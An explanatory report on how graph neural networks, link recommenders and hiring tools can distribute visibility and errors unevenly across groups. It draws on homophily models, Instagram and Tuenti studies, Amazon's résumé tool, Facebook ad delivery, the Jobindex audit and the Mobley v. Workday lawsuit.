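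People with few connections can get low scores even when a model predicts their links accurately. *Networked Inequality* cites a 2022 study by Wang and Derr, who found that link prediction was often more accurate for poorly connected nodes. A platform could predict an unknown engineer's few future contacts very well and still rarely suggest that engineer to anyone.

### Popular jobs and minority tastes

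In many recommenders, the graph connects users only to items, such as films or vacancies. LightGCN is a widely used model for these graphs. According to *Post-hoc Popularity Bias Correction in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2025), it keeps a GCN's neighbourhood averaging but drops most of the other steps, then scores each item by multiplying its embedding with the user's. *Graph-Structured Driven Dual Adaptation for Mitigating Popularity Bias* (2025) defines the averaging step using the same normalised matrix as a GCN, so an item's embedding can grow with the square root of its number of users.

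For example, Clara is looking for part-time engineering work. A small firm's part-time vacancy has 10 applicants, whose embeddings have an average similarity of 0.6 to hers. A large firm's full-time vacancy has 1,000 applicants, with an average similarity of 0.08. Plain averaging would rank the part-time job first. But if all applicants are equally active, one normalised layer multiplies each average by the square root of the number of applicants. The part-time job then scores about 1.9 and the full-time job about 2.5, so the full-time job ranks first.

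This affects both Clara and the small firm. If she and others apply for the jobs at the top of their lists, the large firm also gains more edges. The example shows how popularity can outweigh a good match. It doesn't show how often this happens, because training can counteract the effect by adjusting the embeddings that go into the averaging.

Results also depend on how a model handles neighbours' neighbours. Suppose Clara has applied for three part-time jobs with 10 applicants each and for the full-time job with 1,000. If nobody else applied for more than one of these jobs, she is linked in two steps to 1,026 other applicants, 999 of whom applied for the full-time job. A model that sampled all of them equally would take 97% of its information about her from those 999. Averaging job by job would reduce their share to about a quarter.

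A job's popularity is somewhat informative, since many people may apply because it pays well. But recommendations get worse when the number of applicants outweighs evidence about what a particular person wants.

### When the errors fall on a protected group

All of these mechanisms can affect people in any group. Clara is affected because she changed careers, and a man who did the same would be too. The errors become a group disparity when one group is more likely to have misleading neighbours, fewer neighbours or less common preferences.

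In the engineering example, suppose 10% of male engineers and 40% of female engineers have contacts like Clara's. The model that weights the two signals separately would correctly identify 90% of the men and 64% of the women, an equal opportunity gap of 26 points. Using profiles alone, it would identify 84% of each. If women were 20% of engineers, the share of all engineers it identified would be almost the same with or without the graph, so the overall figure would not show the loss to women. If 10% of each sex had such contacts, there would be no gap, though career changers would still get worse results.

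Differences in the number of contacts probably matter less. In the earlier example, where the model uses only the neighbours' average, having 15% fewer contacts (roughly the gap between Black and White members on LinkedIn) would lower accuracy by about half a point for engineers with 25 contacts and two points for those with 4. Larger differences, such as those between recent immigrants and people who have worked in a country for decades, could matter more.

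*A Comparative Analysis of Bias Amplification in Graph Neural Network Approaches* (Chizari, Shoeibi and Moreno-García, 2023) examines overall bias in recommenders, and *Quantifying Fairness Disparities in Graph-Based Neural Network Recommender Systems for Protected Groups* (Chizari, Tajfar and colleagues, 2023) examines differences between groups. In the Dutch job data described earlier, OKRA had a smaller gap between rural and urban candidates than Doc2Vec, a text-only model that was also much less accurate.

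A group can therefore get worse results than others from a GNN and still do better than it would without one. LinkSAGE's gains were largest for members with little data, for whom noisy averages should be the biggest problem. Information from a few neighbours was apparently better for them than almost none.

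## How recommending people to one another distributes visibility

A job platform's people recommender can affect which candidates recruiters come across and which employees a job seeker could ask for a referral. A person or group's visibility is the share of the recommender's suggestions that include them.

Most research on visibility is about graph algorithms simpler than GNNs, and about general social networks rather than job platforms. Like GNNs, these algorithms use the pattern of edges, so they are a useful test of how a recommender can affect a group's visibility when its only data is who is connected to whom.

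### Simpler ways to recommend a contact

Friends-of-friends scoring counts the two-step paths between two people. If Ana follows Ben and Ben follows Clara, the algorithm may suggest Clara to Ana, and each additional contact who links them in this way raises Clara's score. A common variant, Adamic-Adar, gives less weight to shared contacts who have many connections. In its usual form, a shared contact with 10 connections counts three times as much as one with 1,000.

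A random-walk recommender starts at Ana, follows edges at random, and ranks people by how often the walk reaches them. PageRank, which Google developed for web pages, uses a walk over the whole network to score everyone's importance. At each step, the walk has a small chance of jumping to a random node. In personalised PageRank, it jumps back to Ana instead, so people near Ana score higher. APPNP, the GNN that keeps mixing in each person's starting value, uses the same idea. Twitter's Who-to-Follow algorithm runs such a walk to find a small circle of accounts close to Ana, then ranks the accounts this circle follows.

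Matrix factorisation gives every user a list of numbers and adjusts the lists until multiplying them roughly reproduces who follows whom. If two users' lists have a high product but no edge connects the users, the system recommends one to the other. The method resembles link prediction with embeddings but uses no message passing or profile data.

### Women and under-16s on Tuenti

None of these algorithms uses anyone's sex or age, but their recommendations can still favour one group. In *The Effect of Homophily on Disparate Visibility of Minorities*, Fabbri, Bonchi and colleagues (2020) applied people recommenders to samples of two social networks, Tuenti and Pokec, and then to synthetic networks where they could set group sizes and homophily.

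Women made up 39% of one Tuenti sample but received about 33% of the recommendations from matrix factorisation. Recommending friends of friends at random gave them about 35%. About four points of the six-point gap therefore came from which users were friends of friends, and the algorithm's ranking added the other two.

The result was the opposite for under-16s, who made up 30% of users but received about 41% of recommendations. Being in the smaller group therefore does not by itself make people less visible.

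Fabbri and colleagues found that minority members lost visibility even compared with majority members who had the same in-degree (number of incoming links), so popularity does not fully explain the differences. One possible reason is that a friends-of-friends recommender can suggest Ana only to people who follow one of her followers. If Ana and Ben each have 10 followers, but each of Ana's followers has 10 followers and each of Ben's has 50, the algorithm could suggest Ana to at most 100 people and Ben to at most 500.

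### Which group's homophily matters

To see why one minority gains and another loses, suppose every user sends the same number of edges. A minority with a share s_m of users and homophily h_m (the measure that subtracts group size) sends s_m + h_m of its edges to its own members. The majority, with share s_M and homophily h_M, sends s_m − h_M of its edges to the minority. Weighting each by the size of the group gives

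minority's share of incoming edges = s_m + (s_m × h_m) − (s_M × h_M)

The minority's homophily raises its share by keeping edges inside the group, while the majority's homophily lowers it. These effects cancel out when the groups have the same Coleman index, which is also the condition for balanced referrals. Under-16s on Tuenti had an h of 0.42, so they would have fallen below a proportional share only if older users had sent more than 88% of their edges to one another.

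Early differences can compound in a growing network because new ties tend to go to people who already have many (preferential attachment). Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, modeled this tendency together with homophily. In their model, the probability that a newcomer connects to someone is proportional to that person's number of ties, multiplied by a homophily parameter h if the two belong to the same group and by 1 − h if they don't. The neutral value of h is 0.5, not zero as in the previous measure.

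If both groups have the same h, f is the minority's share of people, and y is its long-run share of connections (counting each tie once for each person in it), then

2y = f + f × hy / [hy + (1 − h)(1 − y)] + (1 − f) × (1 − h)y / [(1 − h)y + h(1 − y)]

The first term on the right counts the ties that minority newcomers start. The other two count the ties that minority members receive from minority and majority newcomers. For a minority of 20%, the equation gives the following shares.

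| Homophily parameter | Minority's share of connections |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (heterophilic) | 40.8% |
| 0.5 (neutral) | 20.0% |
| 0.6 | 17.3% |
| 0.75 | 16.0% |
| 0.9 | 17.5% |
| 1.0 (no ties between groups) | 20.0% |

Moderate homophily is worst for the minority, a pattern that *Minorities in networks and algorithms* (2022), a review of this research, calls unexpected. When homophily is 0.75, the majority forms few ties to the minority, but minority newcomers still form many of theirs with popular majority members. At 1.0, the two groups form no ties with each other, so the minority recovers its share of connections, but in a job network it would lose every referral from the majority.

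Karimi and colleagues checked their model against real networks of scientific collaborations, citations, dating and sexual contacts. As in the model, how high the minority ranked by number of ties depended on group size and homophily.

### When PageRank and Who-to-Follow rank a minority too low

In *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021) extended the model to networks where following someone does not mean being followed back, and where each group's homophily can be set separately. Each synthetic network had 2,000 people and about 6,000 edges. The minority's share ranged from 10% to 50%, and each group's homophily parameter from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The researchers generated ten networks for every combination and ranked everyone with PageRank and with Who-to-Follow.

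For each network, they compared the minority's share of the top 5%, the top 10% and so on with its share of the population, then averaged the differences. They counted a ranking as fair if the average was within five percentage points of zero. Minorities were often under-represented when the majority was homophilic and over-represented when it was heterophilic. When both groups were homophilic, the ranking was fair only if the minority was more homophilic than the majority. In a statistical model of the PageRank results, the majority's homophily accounted for 61% of the explanatory importance, the minority's for 31% and group size for 8%.

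A minority that was under-represented in the top 5% usually stayed under-represented until the shortlist covered about 80% of everyone. A recruiter who looked at 200 candidates instead of 50 would see more minority candidates, but they would usually still make up less than their share of the list.

The researchers also switched off each mechanism in turn. Preferential attachment alone concentrated high scores on a few people but did not favour either group on average, whereas homophily alone could produce both that concentration and a gap between groups. Of four real networks, preferential attachment alone best explained the rankings in the citation and retweet networks. The model with both mechanisms better fitted the links between political blogs and those between Wikipedia pages about American politicians, where women were the minority.

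The two research groups set homophily differently, which helps explain why these results seem to contradict the evidence that homophily makes a minority more visible. In a later study, Fabbri and colleagues tested a network with a 30% minority in which both groups sent 90% of their edges to their own members. By the formula above, the minority would receive 34% of all edges. When Espín-Noboa and colleagues give both groups a parameter of 0.8, a 70% majority also initially sends about 90% of its edges to its own members, but the minority sends only about 63% of its edges to its own members because it has fewer of them to choose from. The minority then receives 26% of all edges. If the next batch of newcomers chooses contacts partly by these in-degrees, the minority gets only 23% of the new edges.

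Espín-Noboa and colleagues suggest that members of a minority could improve their ranking by connecting more with one another. This may work in citation networks, where a high rank is valuable in itself. It could be poor advice for job seekers, because the contacts they give up may be the ones who hear about vacancies. The model ranks people but doesn't measure whether a higher rank leads to a job.

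### A glass ceiling for Instagram's female majority

The larger group can also lose visibility. Ana-Andreea Stoica, Christopher Riederer and Augustin Chaintreau studied 550,000 Instagram users, 54% of them women, using data collected before the site made it easier to connect with friends of friends. Martineau (2018), in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*, reports that men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on men's photos as on women's, while women were only 1.1 times as likely to favour women's photos.

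If men and women were equally active, these preferences would give women about 53% of all likes and comments, just one point below their share of users. But women's share was lower among more popular accounts. They held 48% of the accounts with likes or comments from at least ten people. The researchers then calculated whom two algorithms would recommend. Women held 36% of the accounts that Adamic-Adar would recommend at least ten times, and 30% of those that a two-step random walk would. (Martineau describes these figures as the percentage of women who reached each level, but the study's chart plots women's share of the accounts at that level.)

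NYU Journalism Projects' *How algorithms pick winners and losers* reports that the gap was widest among the most popular 0.1% of accounts, where women received 26% of recommendations and men 74%. It is less clear how far women's share fell, because NYU Journalism Projects puts women at 52% of this group and Martineau at 54%, but slides by Stoica (2020) state that men already held most of the high-degree accounts.

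The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) sets out the study's mathematical model, which explains how a small difference can grow toward the top. Each newcomer belongs to the minority with probability r, which is below one half. The newcomer either picks an existing person at random or copies one of a random person's edges. Copying favours people who are already popular. If the chosen person belongs to the other group, the edge forms only with probability ρ, and if it doesn't form, the newcomer tries again. To add a recommender, the researchers let some newcomers find their contact by a two-step random walk instead.

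They proved that the minority's share of edges settles below r without the recommender, and lower still with it. They also proved that popularity follows a power law in each group, with different exponents, so the ratio between the groups changes by a constant factor each time popularity increases tenfold. Suppose women outnumber men 54 to 46 among all accounts, and the ratio of women to men falls by 37% with each tenfold increase in followers. Women would then make up 43% of accounts with at least 10 followers, 32% of those with at least 100, and 23% of those with at least 1,000.

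The proof does not directly cover Instagram because it assumes the same ρ for both groups, which means the smaller group always loses visibility. On Instagram, the larger group lost visibility. The researchers attribute this to men's stronger homophily, which they still found after accounting for how much people posted. But the figures of 1.2 and 1.1 would also fit equal homophily of about 1.15 in both groups if everyone liked men's photos about 4% more than women's. That 4% could reflect the quality of the photos or a bias against women, and the two ratios alone cannot separate these explanations. Either way, the algorithms widened an existing gap. The researchers calculated the recommendations themselves, so the results do not show what Instagram's own system later did.

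### Twenty rounds of recommendations

A recommender also changes the network it learns from. When users accept its suggestions, the new connections are added to the graph, and the platform retrains the model on that graph. A disparity in the first round of recommendations can therefore affect every later round.

Fabbri and colleagues simulated this loop in their long-term study, starting from the Tuenti sample with half a million users. In each of 20 rounds, a random 20% of users received three recommendations of friends of friends and accepted one on average. This added about 2 million edges to the original 2.8 million. The researchers also used four versions of the network in which they had changed group labels and rewired edges.

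The table shows these four versions. The fourth column applies the formula above, assuming that everyone sends equally many edges.

| Minority's share of users | Minority's h | Majority's h | Minority's share of incoming edges at the start | Minority's share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0 | 14% | Above its share of users, and rising |
| 45% | 0.50 | 0 | 67.5% | Above its share of users, and rising |
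| 30% | −0.25 | 0 | 22.5% | Below its share of users, and falling slightly |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 34% | Above its share of users, and rising |

In every version, when the minority's share of incoming edges was higher than its share of users, so was its share of recommendations, and the same held when it was lower. The size of the change depended on the algorithm. Matrix factorisation quickly increased a homophilic minority's share, which then levelled off, whereas SALSA, the random-walk method behind Who-to-Follow, was still increasing it after 20 rounds. Adamic-Adar and random friend-of-friend choice had much smaller effects.

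None of these versions of the simulation combines a strongly homophilic majority with a less homophilic minority, the case where Espín-Noboa and colleagues found minorities ranked too low. The simulation therefore does not support the general claim that homophilic minorities gain from recommendation.

The study also concludes that the minority's homophily determines how fast the disparity grows and that the minority's size determines how large the disparity gets. However, the description of the underlying results attributes the speed to size and the magnitude to homophily, so the conclusion is not reliable.

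### A visible group with invisible members

A group's share of recommendations can rise while many of its members lose much of their visibility. In the version with a homophilic 10% minority, the best-connected 1% of the minority received more than 75% of its recommendations after five rounds. These roughly 500 people, out of 50,000, each appeared on average about 300 times as often as one of the rest. In the heterophilic version, the majority had the same problem, and the recommender suggested only its top 3% after 15 rounds. Adamic-Adar was less extreme, but about 20% of each group still consistently received 75% of its recommendations.

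If Ana belonged to the first minority, she could learn little about her own chances from a report showing that her group was over-represented. An employer could meet a target for minority candidates in its recommendations while seeing the same few people each time.

Changing how users accepted recommendations made little difference. Some simulated users always took the first suggestion, some chose at random, and some favoured suggestions near the top, but none considered the other person's group. In the LinkedIn experiment, real users were less likely to accept requests from Black profiles, so acceptance could add to a disparity that in this simulation came only from the network and the algorithm. The simulation also added edges only through recommendations, and users never dropped a contact.

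### Embeddings and popularity

In *Link recommendations* (2022), Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues ran five algorithms for 30 rounds on networks of 1,000 people with about 30 edges each. In every round, each person added an edge to the top suggestion and dropped a random existing one. By the end, someone with 30 edges would have replaced a little over 60% of the original ones. The researchers measured the minority's visibility by its share of the top 10% in PageRank, not by counting recommendations.

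| Algorithm | Whom it suggests | Inequality in followers | Minority's visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised PageRank | People whom walks from the user often reach | Rose | Mostly unchanged, with some large falls |
| Who-to-Follow | People whom the user's circle follows | Rose | Mostly unchanged, with some large falls |
| Two-hops | People with the most two-step paths from the user | Rose | Mostly unchanged, with some large falls |
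| Common-followed | People who follow the same accounts | Rose | Often changed sharply, in either direction |
| Node2Vec | People with similar embeddings | Fell | Changed less, in either direction |

Under the first three algorithms, the minority lost the most visibility when both groups were heterophilic. It had started out over-represented because the majority sent it so many edges, and it then lost part of this advantage. Some of the losses therefore brought it closer to a proportional share. Losing visibility does not always make the outcome less fair, although it can still reduce people's opportunities.

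When both groups had a homophily parameter of 0.8, the same three algorithms strengthened connections to the majority and made the minority less visible. With 0.7 for the majority and 0.9 for the minority, they strengthened connections within the minority and made it more visible. This fits the earlier formula, under which a 30% minority would initially receive 26% of incoming edges with the first pair of values and 35% with the second.

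Node2Vec is the closest of the five to a GNN. It takes short random walks through the network and gives similar embeddings to people who appear on the same walks. Unlike a GNN, it uses no profile data or message passing. Its recommendations spread followers more evenly, perhaps because a person does not have to be popular to be near others in the embedding space. That result may not hold for GNNs that use the normalised average, since their scores can rise with the number of connections.

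Ferrara and colleagues did not test their findings on real data, and they assumed that all five algorithms made equally relevant suggestions. An algorithm that spreads visibility by suggesting irrelevant people would be little use to a job seeker. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara's doctoral thesis (2026), reprints this study as its work on link recommendation, so the embedding method it tests is still Node2Vec, not a GNN.

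Research on real platforms supports the finding about popularity. Ferrara and colleagues cite a study in which the most popular Twitter users gained substantially more followers than average from the site's Who-to-Follow feature. They also cite research showing that recommendations on Tumblr and Flickr favoured well-connected users, and that the effect on people's positions in IBM's internal social network depended on the algorithm. As Ferrara and colleagues describe them, these findings concern popular and less popular users, not women or ethnic minorities. Whether either group lost visibility would depend on how many of its members were already popular.

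### When closing triangles reduces segregation

When Ana and Clara both know Ben but not each other, the three form an open triangle, which a friends-of-friends recommendation closes by connecting Ana and Clara. The tendency of such triangles to close is called triadic closure. In a homophilic network, it might seem certain to increase segregation, since a friend's friends are likely to be similar too.

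Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*, prove that the opposite can happen. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80% of everyone's ties are with their own group. As in the earlier example of paths through a network, only 68% of two-step paths lead back to the same group, so 32% of open triangles would connect people from different groups. Closing one at random is therefore more likely to create a cross-group tie than the existing pattern, in which 20% of ties cross. If c is the current cross-group share, the share among open triangles is

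2c(1 − c)

This is larger than c whenever c is below one half. The theorem also covers groups of different sizes and more than two groups. In a large network where ties form independently, closing a random triangle increases the cross-group share if and only if there is homophily. With two groups of unequal size, closing a random triangle also improves the minority's average centrality relative to the majority's.

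Closing triangles increases integration only if it produces a larger share of cross-group ties than people would form otherwise. Introducing two strangers at random would create a cross-group tie 50% of the time, which is more often than closing a triangle does. But people rarely choose contacts at random. If they were four times as likely to connect with a given member of their own group as with a given member of the other, only 20% of new ties would cross groups, a smaller share than closing triangles would produce. With these numbers, the two shares would be equal if people were about 2.1 times as likely to choose a given member of their own group.

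Abebe and colleagues find a stronger effect in a growing network, where newcomers first choose some contacts directly and then meet others through them. Suppose each newcomer chooses eight people from their own group and two from the other, then adds ten friends of friends, eight through the same-group contacts and two through the cross-group ones. In the long run, 29% of ties cross groups, compared with 20% if newcomers chose all 20 contacts directly in the same proportions. The researchers tested the model on citations among more than 1.5 million academic papers, treating fields of study as groups, and the effect of triadic closure (forming ties with friends of friends) closely matched their theory. But authors looking for relevant papers may not behave like people choosing professional contacts.

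These theorems assume that every open triangle is equally likely to close. But a recommender usually shows people with the most shared contacts first, which can reverse the result. Suppose the two groups have 1,000 people each, and everyone has about 20 contacts in their own group and five in the other. If ties otherwise form at random, two unconnected people share 0.425 contacts on average if they are in the same group and 0.2 if they are not.

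| Shared contacts needed for a recommendation | Cross-group share of possible recommendations |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 34% |
| At least 2 | 20% |
| At least 3 | 11% |

If a platform suggested anyone who shared at least one contact with the user, the cross-group share of ties would rise above the current 20%. If it required two shared contacts, the share would stay almost unchanged. If it required three, a typical user would have about nine possible recommendations from their own group and one from the other, and the network would become more segregated. Real networks are more tightly clustered than this example, so the thresholds would differ, but favouring people with the most shared contacts would still tend to favour same-group pairs.

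### When privileged people choose only one another

All these models assume some preference for one's own group. *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks Through Link Recommendations* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows that a professional network can become segregated without that preference. In its model, everyone needs one opportunity, such as a job or a referral. People who receive more than one pass the extras to randomly chosen contacts. One group, the privileged, tends to receive more opportunities from family, education or other sources outside the platform.

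Suppose privileged people have an 80% chance of finding an opportunity on their own and unprivileged people have a 40% chance. A privileged contact has a 10% chance of passing one on, and an unprivileged contact has a 2% chance. A contact helps only someone who would not find an opportunity alone, so a privileged contact raises a privileged person's chance by 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points.

| | Gain from a privileged contact | Gain from an unprivileged contact |
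|---|---|---|
| Privileged person | 2.0 points | 0.4 points |
| Unprivileged person | 6.0 points | 1.2 points |

If each person loses the equivalent of one point by finding and keeping a contact, privileged people will connect only with one another. Unprivileged people would like privileged contacts but can get only unprivileged ones. Yet a tie between the groups would produce the largest total gain, 6.4 points, compared with 4.0 for a tie between two privileged people and 2.4 for a tie between two unprivileged people.

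A platform can change this by recommending cross-group contacts, for instance through fairness-aware link prediction. In the model, a tie normally subtracts points, but a recommended tie does not, so a privileged person accepts one even for a gain of 0.4 points. Dwork and colleagues prove that such recommendations reduce inequality and increase the number of opportunities people use, because fewer opportunities go to people who already have one. Without recommendations, inequality can grow beyond its starting level.

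The proof works only if the groups' starting prospects differ enough. It also assumes that a recommended contact takes no effort to maintain, although keeping in touch with someone willing to pass on job leads usually takes some.

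## Documented discrimination in hiring tools and job advertising

Most evidence of discrimination in real hiring software concerns systems that process text or choose who sees an advertisement. Nobody has shown that any of these systems used a GNN, but several learned from past hiring, contacts or clicks, as LinkedIn's graph models do.

### Amazon's abandoned résumé tool

In October 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had built and then abandoned a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Engineers started work in 2014 and trained the tool on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015, Amazon had noticed that the tool favoured men for software and other technical jobs. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and résumés from graduates of two women's colleges.

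The engineers made the tool ignore those terms, but they could not rule out that it would sort applicants by sex in other ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Reuters's sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations without relying on them alone. No court ruled on the tool.

Reuters described models that recognised about 50,000 terms in résumés, but it did not mention a graph. A graph could have made the problem harder to fix. If it connected people through their colleges, a women's college would be a node connected almost only to women, and a GNN could infer sex from those edges even after the engineers deleted the college's name from every résumé.

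### Job advertising on Facebook

In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job advertisements on Facebook with the same target audience and budget, but Facebook showed them to audiences that differed by gender and race. The audience for lumber jobs was 90% men and 72% white, the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% women, and the audience for taxi jobs was about 75% Black.

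Advertisements on Facebook compete for each space, and Facebook earns more by showing an advertisement to people likely to respond to it, so a small difference in predicted clicks can have a large effect on who sees it. Suppose an employer pays $1 per click, and Facebook predicts that 1.2% of men and 1.0% of women will click. A thousand views are then worth $12 if the viewers are men and $10 if they are women. If a shoe shop offers $11 for a thousand views by either group, Facebook will show the job advertisement to the men and the shop's advertisement to the women.

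The researchers also made some pictures so transparent that people could not see them but software could still detect them. The skew remained, so Facebook's software must have been using the pictures' content to predict who would respond, not just reacting to users' clicks.

Some of the skew could still reflect who was qualified for each job. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) therefore compared advertisements for the same work at companies whose staff differed by gender. For example, delivery drivers for Domino's are mostly men, while those for Instacart are more often women. Facebook showed the Domino's advertisement to a larger share of men than the Instacart one. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, but they tested its advertising, not the job recommendations that its graph models helped to rank.

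The result on Facebook resembles the effect of referrals, since an advertisement for a job at a mostly male company reached mostly men. Friendships could have contributed if Facebook predicted users' clicks partly from their friends' clicks. The auditors could see only who received the advertisements, so they could not identify the model or its inputs.

After a settlement with civil rights groups in 2019, Facebook stopped letting American advertisers target job advertisements by age, sex or postcode. This change does not address skew in delivery, which arises after the advertiser has chosen the audience. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch users. In October 2025, France's Défenseur des droits found indirect sex discrimination in the delivery of job advertisements, and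 Meta said it disagreed. Neither body's findings are binding in the way a court judgment is.

### Recruiters and a recommender at Jobindex

Outside auditors rarely learn how many men and women a recruitment system passed over. Kaya and Bogers (2026) could count them in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* because Kaya works for Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Jobindex is also a recruitment agency. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 people per vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender has first given them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip. It processes the job advertisement and the CV together to score how well they match, and does not use a graph.

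Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs, birth dates and sex from its recruiters. Where candidates had not stated their sex, the researchers inferred it from first names, a method that was right about 99% of the time when they checked it on people whose sex they knew. They analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months and calculated

ratio = (share of available women selected) / (share of available men selected)

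A ratio of 1 means that women and men were equally likely to be selected.

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The recommender's full list of 100 | 0.642 |
| The top of that list, cut to the number of people recruiters contacted | 0.699 |
| People recruiters contacted after skipping the list | 0.813 |
| People recruiters contacted after using the list | 0.854 |
| – those they took from the list | 0.791 |
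| – those they found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

If Jobindex had automatically contacted the recommender's top candidates, it would have contacted women at about 70% of the rate for men. Recruiters working without the recommender's list contacted women at 81% of the rate for men. American regulators treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign, though Kaya and Bogers note that this rule of thumb may not suit Europe.

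Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the recommender together produce the fairest lists. They report a gain of 0.063 over recruiters alone, but the averages in their table differ by 0.041. The larger figure matches the gain for candidates found by searching afterwards, so it is unclear which difference they tested for significance.

The vacancies also differed, because recruiters chose when to use the list. The recommender's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 where recruiters used the list and 0.699 on average across all vacancies, so the ratio must have been about 0.68 where they skipped it. What recruiters did with the list cannot explain that difference of 0.03, which could account for most of the 0.041. A firmer comparison looks only at vacancies where recruiters used the list. The people they contacted had a ratio of 0.854, against 0.710 if they had followed the ranking.

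None of these ratios accounts for people's occupations or qualifications. Suppose 80% of women work in care and 80% of men in construction, and recruiters contact 10% of everyone in care and 20% of everyone in construction. They treat women and men in each field identically, but overall they contact 12% of women and 18% of men, a ratio of 0.67. The recommender's ratio rose slightly during the study even though Jobindex never retrained it, which suggests that the mix of people in the database affects the ratio.

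Occupation does not explain the whole gap in the recruiters' choices. When Kaya and Bogers compared people within the same job category, recruiters still favoured men in about 85% of the 87 categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs, but 1.39 for executives and 2.43 for medical secretaries. These categories are broad, so they give little indication of whether a particular candidate was qualified. Kaya and Bogers give no such breakdown for the recommender, so occupation might explain much of the recommender's low ratio. It would not explain why recruiters filling the same vacancies came closer to parity.

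Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recommender learned from data from the years when recruiters could still see names and photographs. Jobindex trained it on candidates' replies to recruiters' messages, so the training data covered only people whom recruiters had chosen to contact. That makes the explanation plausible, but Kaya and Bogers did not test it. More balanced lists did not get fewer positive replies, and the correlation between balance and positive replies was slightly positive, at 0.067.

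Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler (2021), cited by Kaya and Bogers, found that recruiters on another recruitment platform sent 4% to 19% fewer contact messages to people from immigrant and minority backgrounds. LinkedIn's job graph records such contacts as edges, so a similar pattern there could carry over into its recommendations.

### An audit of text embeddings

Many matching systems compare embeddings of CVs and job advertisements, and LinkedIn's STAR system used text embeddings as the starting values for its GNN. If text embeddings differ between groups, a graph model that starts from them could therefore contain that difference before any message passing.

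In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) looked for such differences in six general-purpose text models. Yadav works for the recruitment company Randstad, but the audit used none of the company's data or production models, and Yadav states that the findings are not Randstad's official view.

The first test used 99,000 short biographies of people in 28 professions. For each profession, Yadav measured how similar the embeddings of men's and women's biographies were, and treated lower similarity as more bias. The base version of one model, E5, scored 0.776. A version trained further to distinguish relevant from irrelevant texts scored 0.764, a difference that chance could explain. A version trained by knowledge distillation, in which a model is trained to reproduce another model's output, scored 0.599, and its similarity fell in all 28 professions.

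This test cannot establish Yadav's conclusion that distillation increases bias, because it does not compare men with other men. If two male nurses' biographies also became less similar to each other, the model may simply have spread all the biographies further apart. When Yadav re-centred the embeddings or removed their main directions of variation, the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed.

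A second test measured whether the models placed a sentence closer to a stereotyped continuation than to one that contradicts the stereotype. Distillation raised E5's preference for stereotypes about professions from 0.0018 to 0.0129. But its race score fell from 0.0094 to about zero, and its gender score (0.0132) was no higher than that of the version trained on relevance (0.0142). Yadav ran 24 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so one or two would probably look significant by chance.

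Little evidence therefore supports the advice to avoid distillation. Yadav also did not measure rankings, so the audit does not show that any candidate would get worse recommendations.

Yadav corrected an earlier analysis that had treated hundreds of millions of pairs of biographies as independent, although they came from only a few thousand people. That analysis had found a difference of 0.0046 to be overwhelmingly statistically significant. Link prediction also scores pairs, and each person appears in many of them, so researchers who count every pair as a separate observation can make the same mistake.

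### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent American lawsuit over hiring software, against Workday, has not yet established whether the software discriminates. Workday sells recruitment software to employers, including about two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and got none of them, and that some rejections arrived within hours.

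In *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on Reuters's reporting, Dayton's BIN 1340 describes two ways the plaintiffs say the tools could have discriminated. Workday allegedly trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so the AI could learn to prefer applicants similar to current employees. The résumé of Mobley, one of the plaintiffs, also names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have revealed his race. Workday disputes the claim about training and says its tools assess only job qualifications.

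*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes Candidate Skills Match, a tool that extracts skills from a job advertisement and an application and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The plaintiffs allege that another tool, Workday Assessment Connector, detects when an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. Workday told the court that the Connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI features. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday's screening combines its AI with existing employees' referrals and recommendations.

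The allegation about referrals is the closest of these cases to homophily in job networks. If an employer hired mostly through its staff's contacts, and software learned to prefer people like those staff, the divided network would affect applicants who were never part of it. This could happen even if the software did not use a graph. Public descriptions of Workday's tools do not mention a GNN, and the allegation remains unproven.

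#### What the court has decided

In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the disparate impact claims against Workday proceed but rejected the claim that the company intended its tools to discriminate. She reasoned that, if the allegations were true, Workday's software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

On May 16, 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and were denied "employment recommendations". Workday argued that it does not recommend anyone and that the collective therefore had no members. Lin cited the ratings from Candidate Skills Match and Workday's website, which advertised AI-driven "job recommendations".

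Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for certification as a "low bar". Mobley had only to allege plausibly that the applicants were in a similar position, and certification only allowed the court to notify people who might want to join. More than 15,000 have joined, but that number does not show how many the software disadvantaged.

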